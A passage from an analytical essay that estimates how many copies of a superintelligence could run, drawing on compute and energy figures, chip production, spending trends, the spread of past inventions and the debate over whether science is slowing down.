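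That might be because today's software is more efficient than the brain, but the comparison is not quite fair, because a brain also sees, controls a body, learns continuously and can do all the tasks that GPT-5 can't. A superintelligence has to be good at practically everything, so the brain may be the safer guide to how much computing power it would need. If a superintelligence took 100 times as much arithmetic as a brain, OpenAI's 2025 hardware could run about 1,200 copies. The brain figure is very uncertain too. Karnofsky's estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s is a tenth of Carlsmith's and would give ten times as many copies.

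### If one superintelligence needs most of the hardware

All these estimates assume that a superintelligence will need about as much computing power to run as some known system, whether a language model or a brain. The most serious objection to premise A is that the first one may need vastly more. Developers can improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer, by running many attempts in parallel and keeping the best, and by giving it more memory. A developer racing to be first would presumably use all of these at once. The first superintelligence might then use most of a data centre's computing power, leaving too little to run a second.

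Even devrandom, who argues for millions of copies, concedes that a group of weaker models might reach human-level ability first, and that this would take more hardware, so fewer copies could run at that point.

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak made a similar argument in dollars. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake, so he expected reliable work to take 10 to 100 attempts at each answer, along with a lot of unspoken reasoning. He concluded that simulating a person with a model of X trillion parameters would cost $10X to $100X per hour. For ten trillion parameters, that is $100 to $1,000, and he thought a system costing $1,000 an hour was unlikely to replace workers at scale. He also pointed out that models already needed dozens of GPUs just to hold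 their parameters, but this point is weaker because hundreds of copies can share the same set of GPUs.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) provides some evidence about what results at the frontier cost. It presents a test of 68 open problems from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected because they were significant and difficult. An AI had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

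Of the five models that Epoch tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. That is around $15 per hour, far below Barak's range. If we assume for illustration that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, each attempt used the equivalent of seven or eight chips. The 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch attributes to OpenAI in 2025 could then run more than 60,000 such attempts at once. Some of the money went on translating the mathematics into Lean, which can be a huge job. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

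Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and ended up with solutions to five of the 68 problems. Individual solutions cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts, including the failures, cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Even so, at $2 an hour per chip, $220,000 would pay for a cluster of 100,000 H100s for just over an hour.

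These runs don't show what the most capable systems need. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch doesn't list the running costs for those solutions, so the most impressive results might also have been the most expensive.

Another way to test the objection is to ask how far extra running compute can make up for a lack of training. Epoch AI estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that a developer who cuts training compute by a factor of ten needs about ten times as much running compute to get the same performance. If a developer's best model fell short of superintelligence by a factor of 1,000 in training compute, and the developer made up the difference by running each copy with 1,000 times as much computation, the hardware could run 520 copies instead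 of 520,000. It would be limited to one copy only if the shortfall were about 500,000-fold. But Epoch says the exchange usually works over just a few orders of magnitude, after which extra running compute adds little. The failed Erdős attempts fit this. Epoch made 172 attempts at the 63 problems that GPT-6 Astra never solved, trying most of them several times.

If that limit also applies to superintelligence, and the first system needs a lot of computing power to run, its developer could run only tens or hundreds of copies on the first day. That is too few to meet even the smallest definition of "very many".

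A reply to the objection comes from the way developers now train models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a large number of tasks, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. The developer has to run the model in order to train it. If the model generates G tokens of its own during training, at a cost of 2N each, the formula becomes

copies = (3D + G) / (T × r)

The more a system generates during training, the more copies the same hardware can run afterwards. Suppose a system trained for 100 days and learned from a million attempts at projects, with each attempt taking a day. The developer must have run an average of 10,000 attempts at once, so it can run 10,000 copies working in the same way once training ends.

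Little public evidence shows how large G is. Dean's best guess is that OpenAI ran GPT-4o for 500 trillion tokens in 2024 to generate training data, which would equal 1.6 million copies each producing ten tokens per second all year. A commenter on devrandom's post notes that people speak of training "an" AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself, when in practice hundreds of instances were playing in parallel. This example shows that the method works in parallel, but AlphaZero is much smaller than a language model, so it doesn't show how many superintelligences would fit on the training hardware.

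The reply also doesn't cover a model that is superintelligent only when given far more computing power per task than it had in training. For example, a developer could train a model on tasks that take an hour, then give the finished model a whole data centre and a month to think. Training such a model would not require enough hardware to run a second copy at that scale.

The other reply is that the first success is rarely the cheapest. When GPT-6 Astra disproved the same Erdős problem in six separate attempts, the cost ranged from $47 to $271, with no change to the model's weights. After a success, developers can also train a smaller model on the outputs of the larger one, a method called distillation, to get similar results with less running compute. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by at least a factor of nine per year, partly because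 hardware got cheaper. If the first superintelligence took up a developer's entire budget and prices kept falling at that rate, the same spending could run about 700 copies after three years and 530,000 after six.

Prices for superintelligence might not fall the way chatbot prices have. But high running costs are a much stronger objection to very many copies within one year than within ten. The objection would hold over ten years only if running costs stayed high permanently, for example because work at that level involves searching through an enormous number of possibilities and no amount of better training can shorten the search.

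## Chips and electricity in the first years

A developer that has just trained a superintelligence can run copies of it on the hardware it already has, but a million or a billion copies might need far more hardware. Premise B is that the chips and electricity for that many copies exist or soon will. Machines may eventually build factories and power stations by themselves, but in the first years people would still have to do most of that work, so the premise depends partly on the speed of ordinary industry.

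### How many AI chips there are

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of these chips were running, because installation takes time. If it takes three months, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in use, and if it takes six, about 12 million.

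Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is still slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, sales that year came to about 13 million. Another 2.5-fold increase in sales would add 33 million in 2026, for a total stock of about 53 million.

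No developer has more than a fraction of this computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind 1.6 million, though the uncertainty ranges overlap a lot. Together with Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI, they used about 6 million, less than half of what was running. The rest did work such as recommending videos or running smaller companies' models.

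So a developer could run about nine times as many copies without waiting for new chips, if everyone else sold or rented their hardware to it. Deals like this already happen on a smaller scale. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year.

Dean published his hardware projections for the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, so there is now more than a year of data to compare them with:

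| | Dean's projection | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| World's AI chips, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 53 million sold, if sales grow 2.5-fold |
| Leading developer's share, late 2025 | 9% | 10% to 15% |
| Leading developer's computing bill, 2025 | $12.5 to $16 billion | About $16 billion |
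| Leading developer's computing bill, 2026 | $30 to $40 billion | About $50 billion planned |
| Power per H100-equivalent, 2025 | 750 W | About 1,090 W at OpenAI |
| Power for all AI data centres, 2025 | 15 GW | 20 to 30 GW |

Dean's estimate was only slightly low for chips but further off for electricity. The 1,090 W comes from dividing the 1.9 GW capacity of OpenAI's data centres by its 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total at over 10 GW. That seems to cover only the chips, and a data centre also has to power its cooling, networking and other equipment. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a site typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, while another Epoch AI estimate uses a factor of 2.5.

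His record so far is some reason to trust his method for forecasting chip production over another year or two, but it isn't evidence for his forecast of superintelligence in 2027.

### Watts per copy

The number of copies that a given amount of electricity can support depends on how much each one uses. On Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents could support 7 million human-equivalent workers. At Dean's 750 W per H100-equivalent, each worker used

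480,000 × 750 W / 7,000,000 ≈ 51 W

Epoch's interval runs from 400,000 workers, at 900 W each, to 300 million, at 1.2 W each. Using OpenAI's actual 1,090 W per H100-equivalent would raise the central figure from 51 W to 75 W per worker. The uncertainty about power is much smaller than the uncertainty about how much work the chips can do.

A human brain uses about 20 W, so a digital worker at 51 W uses about two and a half times as much, even though it can do only some of a person's tasks. A superintelligence might need much more, but nobody knows how much, so the table below assumes three values: 51 W, a thousand times that and a million times that.

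Data centres of every kind, including those that run websites and email, used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 GW. The world's power stations generate about 32,000 TWh a year, an average of 3,650 GW.

| Power available | 51 W each | 51 kW each | 51 MW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1 GW site | 20 million | 20,000 | 20 |
| AI chips running at the end of 2025 (16 million at 750 W, or 12 GW) | 230 million | 230,000 | 230 |
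| All data centres of 2025 (55 GW) | 1.1 billion | 1.1 million | 1,100 |
| All the world's electricity (3,650 GW) | 72 billion | 72 million | 72,000 |

With all the electricity that data centres used in 2025, a thousand superintelligences could draw up to 55 MW each, a million up to 55 kW, and a billion up to 55 W. So a billion is only just possible at the lowest of the three values. With all the world's electricity, a billion could draw up to 3.65 kW each, but that would leave nothing for anyone else. A thousand is very hard to rule out, because it would be impossible only if each superintelligence needed more than about 70,000 H100-equivalents.

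The data-centre row overstates what could have run in 2025, because most of those buildings contain ordinary servers that couldn't run a large AI model at any useful speed. The AI chip row is a better guide.

Two pieces of evidence suggest where in the table to look. The first is an estimate in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) of how fast the world's 3.4 million newest Nvidia chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. Together, the chips could write 20 billion tokens per second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of text to read, but only 500 million if it came with 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. So the same copy can need forty times as much hardware, and therefore power, to write at the same speed when it has more text to hold in memory.

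The other is GPT-6 Astra's work on Erdős problems. Each of its two solutions in Epoch's main test used roughly the equivalent of seven or eight H100s, or about 6 kW, over a hundred times 51 W. A superintelligence doing its best work may well belong in the middle column or to the right of it. It might use much less for routine work.

### What the brain's energy use can tell us

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts, about half of all the power humanity uses, whereas the brain uses about 10 watts. If he was right, humanity's entire energy use could run only about two such computers. Matching the brain's efficiency would take about 40 doublings, or 120 years if efficiency doubled every three years.

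Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, works backwards from Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts to find what Krauss must have assumed. An average computer of the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates for the brain. The estimates Sandberg mentions range from 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second, so multiplying one of them by the energy per operation can give almost any answer. With Carlsmith's figure of 10^15, one H100 is enough for a brain and uses about a kilowatt including cooling, ten billion times less than Krauss's figure.

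(Sandberg also corrects Krauss on the trend, since at the time the energy per operation was halving every 1.57 years. But Krauss's three years turned out closer to what followed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the efficiency of leading AI chips.)

Sandberg's more important point is that the energy a brain needs for a task is a poor guide to what a machine would need for the same task. The brain uses much of its energy to keep cells alive and ready, which a machine doesn't have to do. Maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and their supporting cells takes 38% of the brain's energy, while firing takes about 13%. The brain's energy supply is so limited that if neurons fired much more than three times per second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

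An AI can also work without simulating neurons in full detail. A full simulation of a neuron's electrical behaviour takes about 1,200 FLOP for each millisecond simulated, but a simplified model with similar behaviour takes 13. Some tasks don't require simulating neurons. A person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer takes a few microseconds because it works on the list directly.

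So a machine might need less power than the brain's 20 W. It might also need more, because nobody knows how to build a machine that does everything a brain does on 20 W. The brain does prove that such efficiency is possible. The world's eight billion human brains use 160 GW, equivalent to under 5% of the world's electricity use. If engineers ever matched the brain's efficiency, even a billion minds of human ability would be a modest load. The comparison is less useful for superintelligences, since evolution has not produced one to measure.

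### From the chip factory to the power socket

Running more copies than the existing hardware allows requires making more chips and connecting them to power, two steps that take very different amounts of time.

TSMC, a company in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all the leading AI chips, usually about 16 weeks before they ship. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced fabrication capacity in 2025. Most of the rest went to phones, laptops and other products, and in an emergency AI companies could outbid phone makers for capacity. But Dean expects fabrication to become a bottleneck after 2027 and to slow the growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. A new factory takes years to build and needs lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes.

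About eight weeks before a chip ships, it goes through advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. The same four designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity. TSMC expanded its capacity from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later, but that still left little spare.

Memory has been scarcer still. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of fast memory chips. Three companies make most of it, and it has to be ready before packaging starts. The four designers bought over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory as well. Epoch AI calls it perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. That December, an executive at Micron, one of the three companies, described "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry. Memory also became more expensive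 for phones, cars and games consoles. The shortage of computing power continued into 2026, when the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30%.

Installation can take up to three months after delivery, although the cloud company CoreWeave had cut this to weeks by late 2025. A chip therefore takes four to seven months to go from the start of fabrication to running. That leaves time for one extra batch in the first year after a superintelligence appears, but not for new factories to help. At the end of that year, the available hardware would be the initial stock plus whatever existing factories had made. At the current pace, that would be roughly two and a half times the initial stock.

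Chip production seriously limits how quickly a developer could make more copies. If the first superintelligence used all its developer's hardware, a year of chip production would bring the total to only two or three copies. To reach a thousand in that year, the developer would have to take over other companies' chips or reduce the computing power each copy needs, probably both.

Electricity supply takes longer to expand than chip supply. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency estimated that building a new transmission line in advanced economies takes four to eight years. Some developers avoid waiting for the grid by installing gas turbines on site, but demand from data centres has created a backlog of turbine orders, according to Latitude Media, and large turbines can take several years to arrive.

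These delays haven't stopped data centres from growing so far. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI finds that computing capacity has doubled every seven months, because the chips also became more efficient. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute project that the largest training runs will each need more than 4 GW by 2030, according to Latitude Media. A site of that size could run 78,000 superintelligences at 51 kW each as soon as training ended.

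Operators install cooling while they construct the building, which usually takes two or three years, so cooling is unlikely to delay a site that already has its power connection. Cooling also uses electricity, which is one reason a site draws at least twice as much power as its chips do.

### What the money allows

Even if every physical bottleneck eased, companies would still have to pay for the chips and data centres. Epoch AI expects total spending on them to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. Five of the largest spenders (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) have been funding much of this from their profits, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that their combined investment was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings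 to cover the difference.

OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. It grew faster than the world's total because OpenAI took a larger share, as Anthropic is also doing. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch calculates that to keep quadrupling each year, spending would then have to more than double annually, even with cheaper chips. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would rise to over $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world output. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

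A cautious estimate for the first decade should assume that spending stays at its 2026 level. Suppose also that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, which is roughly the historical rate. Factories would then make 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and about 460 million in 2036. If operators retired every chip after five years, around 1.4 billion H100-equivalents would be running at the end of 2036, 27 times the stock at the end of 2026.

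The electricity for this would be manageable. A dollar's worth of AI chips uses about as much power as it did years ago, because the chips have become more efficient about as fast as they have become cheaper. Each year's chips would need between 23 GW (at the 700 W that Dean projected for 2026) and 36 GW (at OpenAI's 1,090 W). Five years' worth running at once would need 115 to 180 GW, or 3% to 5% of the world's present electricity supply.

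On Epoch's central estimate, each H100-equivalent supports about 15 human-equivalent workers. The hardware of 2036 could then run:

| Hardware per superintelligence | Copies in 2036 |
|---|---|
| The same as one human-equivalent worker in 2025 | 21 billion |
| 1,000 times as much | 21 million |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 21,000 |

Even in the last row, there would be enough chips to run a thousand copies. There would be enough for a million if each copy needed no more than about 20,000 times the hardware of a 2025 digital worker, and for a billion if each needed no more than about 20 times that hardware. These figures assume that the superintelligences use all the world's AI chips. A single developer with 15% of the chips could run about 3 million copies in the middle row.

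The calculation leaves out software improvements, which would raise the numbers, and wars, trade restrictions and a crash in AI investment, which would lower them. It also starts in 2026, although nobody had built a superintelligence by then. A later start would mean more hardware on the first day but less certainty that the price trend would still hold.

### Whether running so many would strain the electricity supply

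The flat-spending estimate starts with the chips and works out the power. Starting with the work instead gives a less comfortable answer. Suppose AI systems did as much work as a billion people. The electricity for a working day would be

tokens per day × price per token × share of the price that covers running costs × electricity's share of those costs ÷ price of electricity

If running costs make up 60% of the price of tokens, electricity is a tenth of those costs, and a kilowatt-hour costs 6 cents, each dollar spent on tokens pays for one kilowatt-hour. If a day's work takes ten million tokens at $1 per million, it uses 10 kWh, and a billion AI workers would use 2,500 TWh over 250 working days. That is about 8% of the electricity the world generates, and five times what data centres used in 2025.

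The number of tokens is by far the most uncertain input. Epoch AI collected some evidence on the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million per person per day, mostly text for the models to read. Apple reportedly allowed some software engineers up to $300 of tokens per day. At that rate, the tokens for a billion workers would take 75,000 TWh of electricity a year, more than twice what the world generates.

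Neither company's figure measures how much human work the tokens replaced. An engineer who spends $300 a day might be supervising the equivalent of ten people, or wasting most of the money. As AI systems take on work that needs more context and judgement, they may have to read more, check more and start again more often, which would use more tokens. But developers also keep finding ways to do the same task with fewer tokens or a smaller model. The 51 W estimate comes to 1.2 kWh per day, an eighth of the 10 kWh estimated here. Both lie within Epoch's interval, so the two estimates are compatible.

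Chips may run short before electricity does. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold per year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. By November, it had found that capacity for the long, document-heavy tasks typical of AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the forecast but well short of tenfold. The demand figures are rough because they count tokens from large and tiny models alike, and Epoch notes that users can switch to smaller models when prices rise. In such a shortage, every copy of a superintelligence would have to displace somebody else's paid work. A developer might accept that for the first thousand copies, which would be worth a great deal, but be less willing to do so for the billionth.

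Forecasts of electricity use in 2030 differ by a factor of about three. In *Energy and AI*, the IEA projected that all data centres would use about 945 TWh that year, nearly twice the 2025 figure. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, the research organisation RAND projected that AI alone would need 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030. A constant demand of 327 GW would use almost 2,900 TWh a year. RAND's upper figure assumes that chip supply keeps growing exponentially, and the memory shortage and limits on spending are reasons to doubt that it will.

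If each human-equivalent worker used 10 kWh per working day, the IEA's 945 TWh would support at most 380 million of them, and RAND's 2,900 TWh would support over a billion. A million would need 2.5 TWh a year, about half a percent of what data centres used in 2025, which any grid could easily supply. But a million superintelligences that each used a thousand times as much would need 2,500 TWh a year, and how soon they could all run would depend on the wait for turbines and transmission lines.

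## Arguing from the pace of past scientific progress

Chip factories and power stations set the pace for the first few years. For the decades after that, people tend to fall back on history. Pereira gives no historical argument for his premise, and Chalmers gives his in half a sentence, but in full it would go something like this:

- Inventions usually go from the first one to very many within decades.
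- Science has not slowed down enough to change that.
- So if someone builds a superintelligence, very many will follow within decades.

### Inventions that multiplied and inventions that didn't

It is easy to find examples of inventions that multiplied, and just as easy to find exceptions:

| Invention | First one | How many followed |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic computer | Mid-1940s | About 2,000 of a single model, the IBM 650, by 1962; over a billion personal computers in use by 2008 |
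| Transistor | 1947 | More than 10^22 by 2018 |
| Human genome sequence | 2003 | About 490,000 in one British study alone by 2023 |
| Crewed Moon landing | 1969 | Six by the end of 1972, none since |
| Supersonic airliner | 1968 | 14 Concordes in airline service, the last until 2003, and a Soviet rival that carried passengers for less than a year |
| Collider on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider | 2008 | No others |
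| Nuclear weapon | 1945 | About 70,000 in 1986, about 12,000 now |

Seven examples can't show how inventions usually turn out, because someone else could pick seven successes or seven failures, and there must be many more failures that nobody remembers. But the list does suggest what separates the successes from the failures.

How quickly a first success can be repeated depends partly on how much the second unit costs compared with the first. The Human Genome Project took 13 years and about $3 billion. Twenty years later, a laboratory could sequence another person's genome for under $1,000, partly because the project had produced a reference genome to compare it with and partly because sequencing machines had improved enormously. Each Moon landing, by contrast, used up a whole Saturn V rocket.

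Demand mattered too. After the United States beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, and two Saturn V rockets never flew. Airlines took out options on more than 70 Concordes, but only the British and French national airlines flew them. Physicists have little use for a second Large Hadron Collider because it would mostly repeat the first one's measurements.

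Governments wanted nuclear weapons and could afford them, so the number of weapons passed a thousand within eight years. It fell after the 1980s because the Cold War ended and the two largest nuclear powers signed treaties to cut their arsenals. Law also restricted Concorde, since the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973.

A trained model looks most like genome sequencing, because another copy usually costs much less than the first. Demand for copies is unlikely to disappear as it did for Moon landings, because a second copy can work on a different problem. No treaty yet limits how many copies anyone may run.

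The comparison changes if each copy needs a vast machine. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the largest training cluster will cost $200 billion in 2030 if investment keeps growing at its recent rate, about forty times the cost of the Large Hadron Collider. If one superintelligence took up the whole cluster, a second would need another $200 billion of hardware, and the buyer would want to know what the second could do that the first couldn't. But a data centre's owner, unlike a collider's, can switch it to newer, more efficient software, so an expensive first copy would probably not stay as expensive as a collider.

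Even a technology as successful as the computer took about sixty years to reach a billion units, doubling roughly every two years. At that rate, superintelligences would reach a billion within a hundred years but not within ten. However, manufacturers had to build every computer, whereas a new program can spread to machines that already exist. ChatGPT reached around 100 million users in about two months because they already had computers or phones and OpenAI needed to add only the servers. The history of hardware is therefore a poor guide to how quickly superintelligences would multiply in their first year.

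### How quickly an AI capability becomes common

The falling price of AI provides more direct evidence. A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the task and the level. Chan and colleagues cite the bottom of that range.

Those figures are prices per token, but newer models often generate far more tokens to answer the same question, so cost per task is a better guide to how much hardware a copy needs. Hans Gundlach and three co-authors at MIT measured the total cost of running each test and found that it fell five- to tenfold per year. Even at the fivefold rate, a budget that pays for one copy today would pay for a thousand in a little over four years, compared with three years at the tenfold rate.

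Both trends cover only a few years and start from capabilities that developers had already reached. A price that falls 900-fold in one year is unlikely to fall as much the next. Part of the fall comes from competition, which lowers what customers pay without reducing the hardware a copy needs.

Another measure is how soon other developers catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. It measures this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier measured a gap of three months and 7 points, so it has widened slightly.

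Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, so a four-month lag may be an underestimate for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Followers may also need much less computation for training. According to estimates by Epoch AI, xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and scores 147 on the index. Six and a half months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scores 148 and took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 86 times less. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and the two scores are too close to rank the models, but the difference in computation would be large even if that figure were several times too high.

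If a similar lag applied to superintelligence, anyone could download the weights within a year, and the number of copies would be limited by the world's stock of suitable chips rather than one company's hardware. But the lag comes from a period when several developers chose to publish their weights. Those developers might stop, and a company or government with the first superintelligence might prevent others from catching up.

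Epoch AI has forecast how many models developers will train with more than 10^26 FLOP. The first model it estimated to have passed that threshold was Grok-3, in February 2025. Its central projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with 61 and 528 as plausible extremes for 2030. Epoch projects the size of the largest training run, assumes that smaller runs will be spread out below it as they were in the past, and counts how many exceed the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses a similar method and estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

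So the number of models above a fixed threshold goes from one to a few hundred in five years. The number near the frontier grows much more slowly. In Epoch's central projection, only 11 models in 2030 use more than a tenth as much training compute as the largest run. Superintelligence is a fixed level of ability, so the count above a fixed threshold is the relevant one, provided that training compute is a fair guide to ability. Kimi K2.5 shows that it is a rough guide at best.

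These are also counts of trained models, not copies. Even the highest projection doesn't reach a thousand by 2030, but one of those models could have a million copies running.

### Whether science is slowing down

The historical argument also depends on science keeping up its pace. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that it might not. The paper splits economic growth into the number of researchers and research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. In the industries, products and firms studied, the number of researchers rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which means research productivity for chips halved about every ten years over roughly four decades.

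But the density kept doubling because the industry kept hiring researchers. Bloom and colleagues show that maintaining this pace now takes many more researchers than it used to, and that the pace would slow if their number stopped growing. Whether AI systems could supply the extra effort depends on the returns to research effort, which the next section discusses.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that ideas have become harder to find. They find that American firms get more patents for a given amount of research than they used to, and that patents still go along with faster productivity growth. The growth that remains after accounting for patents has fallen. These findings are reassuring only if a patent today represents as big an idea as a patent in 1980. If firms now split the same invention into more patents, the number could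 rise while ideas became harder to find.

*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them. It treats the slower growth of the last fifty years as an exception to a much longer history of acceleration. That may be right, but a fifty-year exception matters when the question is whether something would happen quickly, and the long-run pattern doesn't guarantee that growth will accelerate in the next fifty years.

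The most famous claim of a slowdown comes from a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, who analysed 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. They wanted to know how often new work makes earlier work obsolete. Their measure, the CD index, looks at what later papers cite:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. A paper scores 1 if all of these later papers cite it and none cite its references, and −1 if they all cite both. The average score fell steeply between 1945 and 2010.

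Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that much of the measured decline comes from missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives it a perfect score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score. Holst and colleagues checked random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents listed without references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them. Such errors were more common for older work, which made the past look more disruptive. When they removed the perfect scores, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank for patents.

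Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) point out in their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, that a fifth of the matched works in the critics' sample weren't research. The sample included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. When they left out everything without references, the average paper's disruptiveness still fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, slightly more than the change over the same period in the age of the papers that scientists cite.

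*Nature* published both sides in August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title, which Vrije Universiteit Brussel gives as "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". Vincent Ginis, who led the critics' work, says the correction doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

The index has other problems. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the growing volume of papers and citations is enough to lower the average score. According to The Economist, their reanalysis suggested that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object to the whole approach. Using data from another study with a similar index, they found that the countries with the highest share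 of disruptive papers were Iraq, at 57.5%, and Nigeria, at 56%, while China had 26.9%. It's hard to believe this ranking reflects which countries make the most breakthroughs.

Some decline in the index probably survives the corrections, but its size and meaning are unclear. The dispute has limited bearing on the spread of superintelligence. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a survey of the literature, notes that even in the original paper, the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same each year. Their share fell because scientists published so much more. And turning one superintelligence into a million would take cheaper chips and more efficient software, which can come from many small improvements.

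Trends in chips are therefore more informative than citations. The energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.57 years by Sandberg's figure, while that of leading AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years by Epoch's. At the first rate, efficiency improves about 83-fold in a decade, and at the second about 13-fold. The two figures cover different kinds of machine, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a real slowdown. At the slower rate, a thousandfold improvement would take 27 years instead of 16. That makes a billion copies within ten years less likely, unless software makes up the difference, but it hardly affects what could happen in a hundred years.

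### Curves that stopped rising

A more general reason to distrust arguments of this kind is that people extrapolate the curves that are still rising. Transistor density is the standard example because it kept doubling for so long, while people rarely chart technologies that stalled, such as airships. Looking only at technologies that kept improving makes progress seem much more reliable than it was.

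Aircraft speed once followed such a curve. The Wright brothers flew at about 30 miles per hour relative to the air in 1903, a rocket plane broke the sound barrier in 1947, and an SR-71 reached 2,193 miles per hour in 1976. That record for jet aircraft still stands, and airliners fly at about the same speed as they did in 1960, though someone extending the earlier trend would have expected much faster planes by now.

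One could reply that superintelligence differs from a randomly chosen invention, because a civilisation can build it only after its chips, software and power supply have come a very long way. A civilisation with such an exceptional record would be more likely than most to keep making progress.

This reply has some force, because it rules out progress stopping before superintelligence, which is where many of the failures would be. But it can't show that progress continues afterwards. The United States also had an exceptional record in spaceflight in 1969, having gone from its first satellite to the Moon in eleven and a half years, but it made its last Moon landing three years later. The effort to be first can also use up the easy improvements. A developer that had already spent as much as it could afford, used the best available chips and heavily optimised its software would find the next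 tenfold gain harder than the last.

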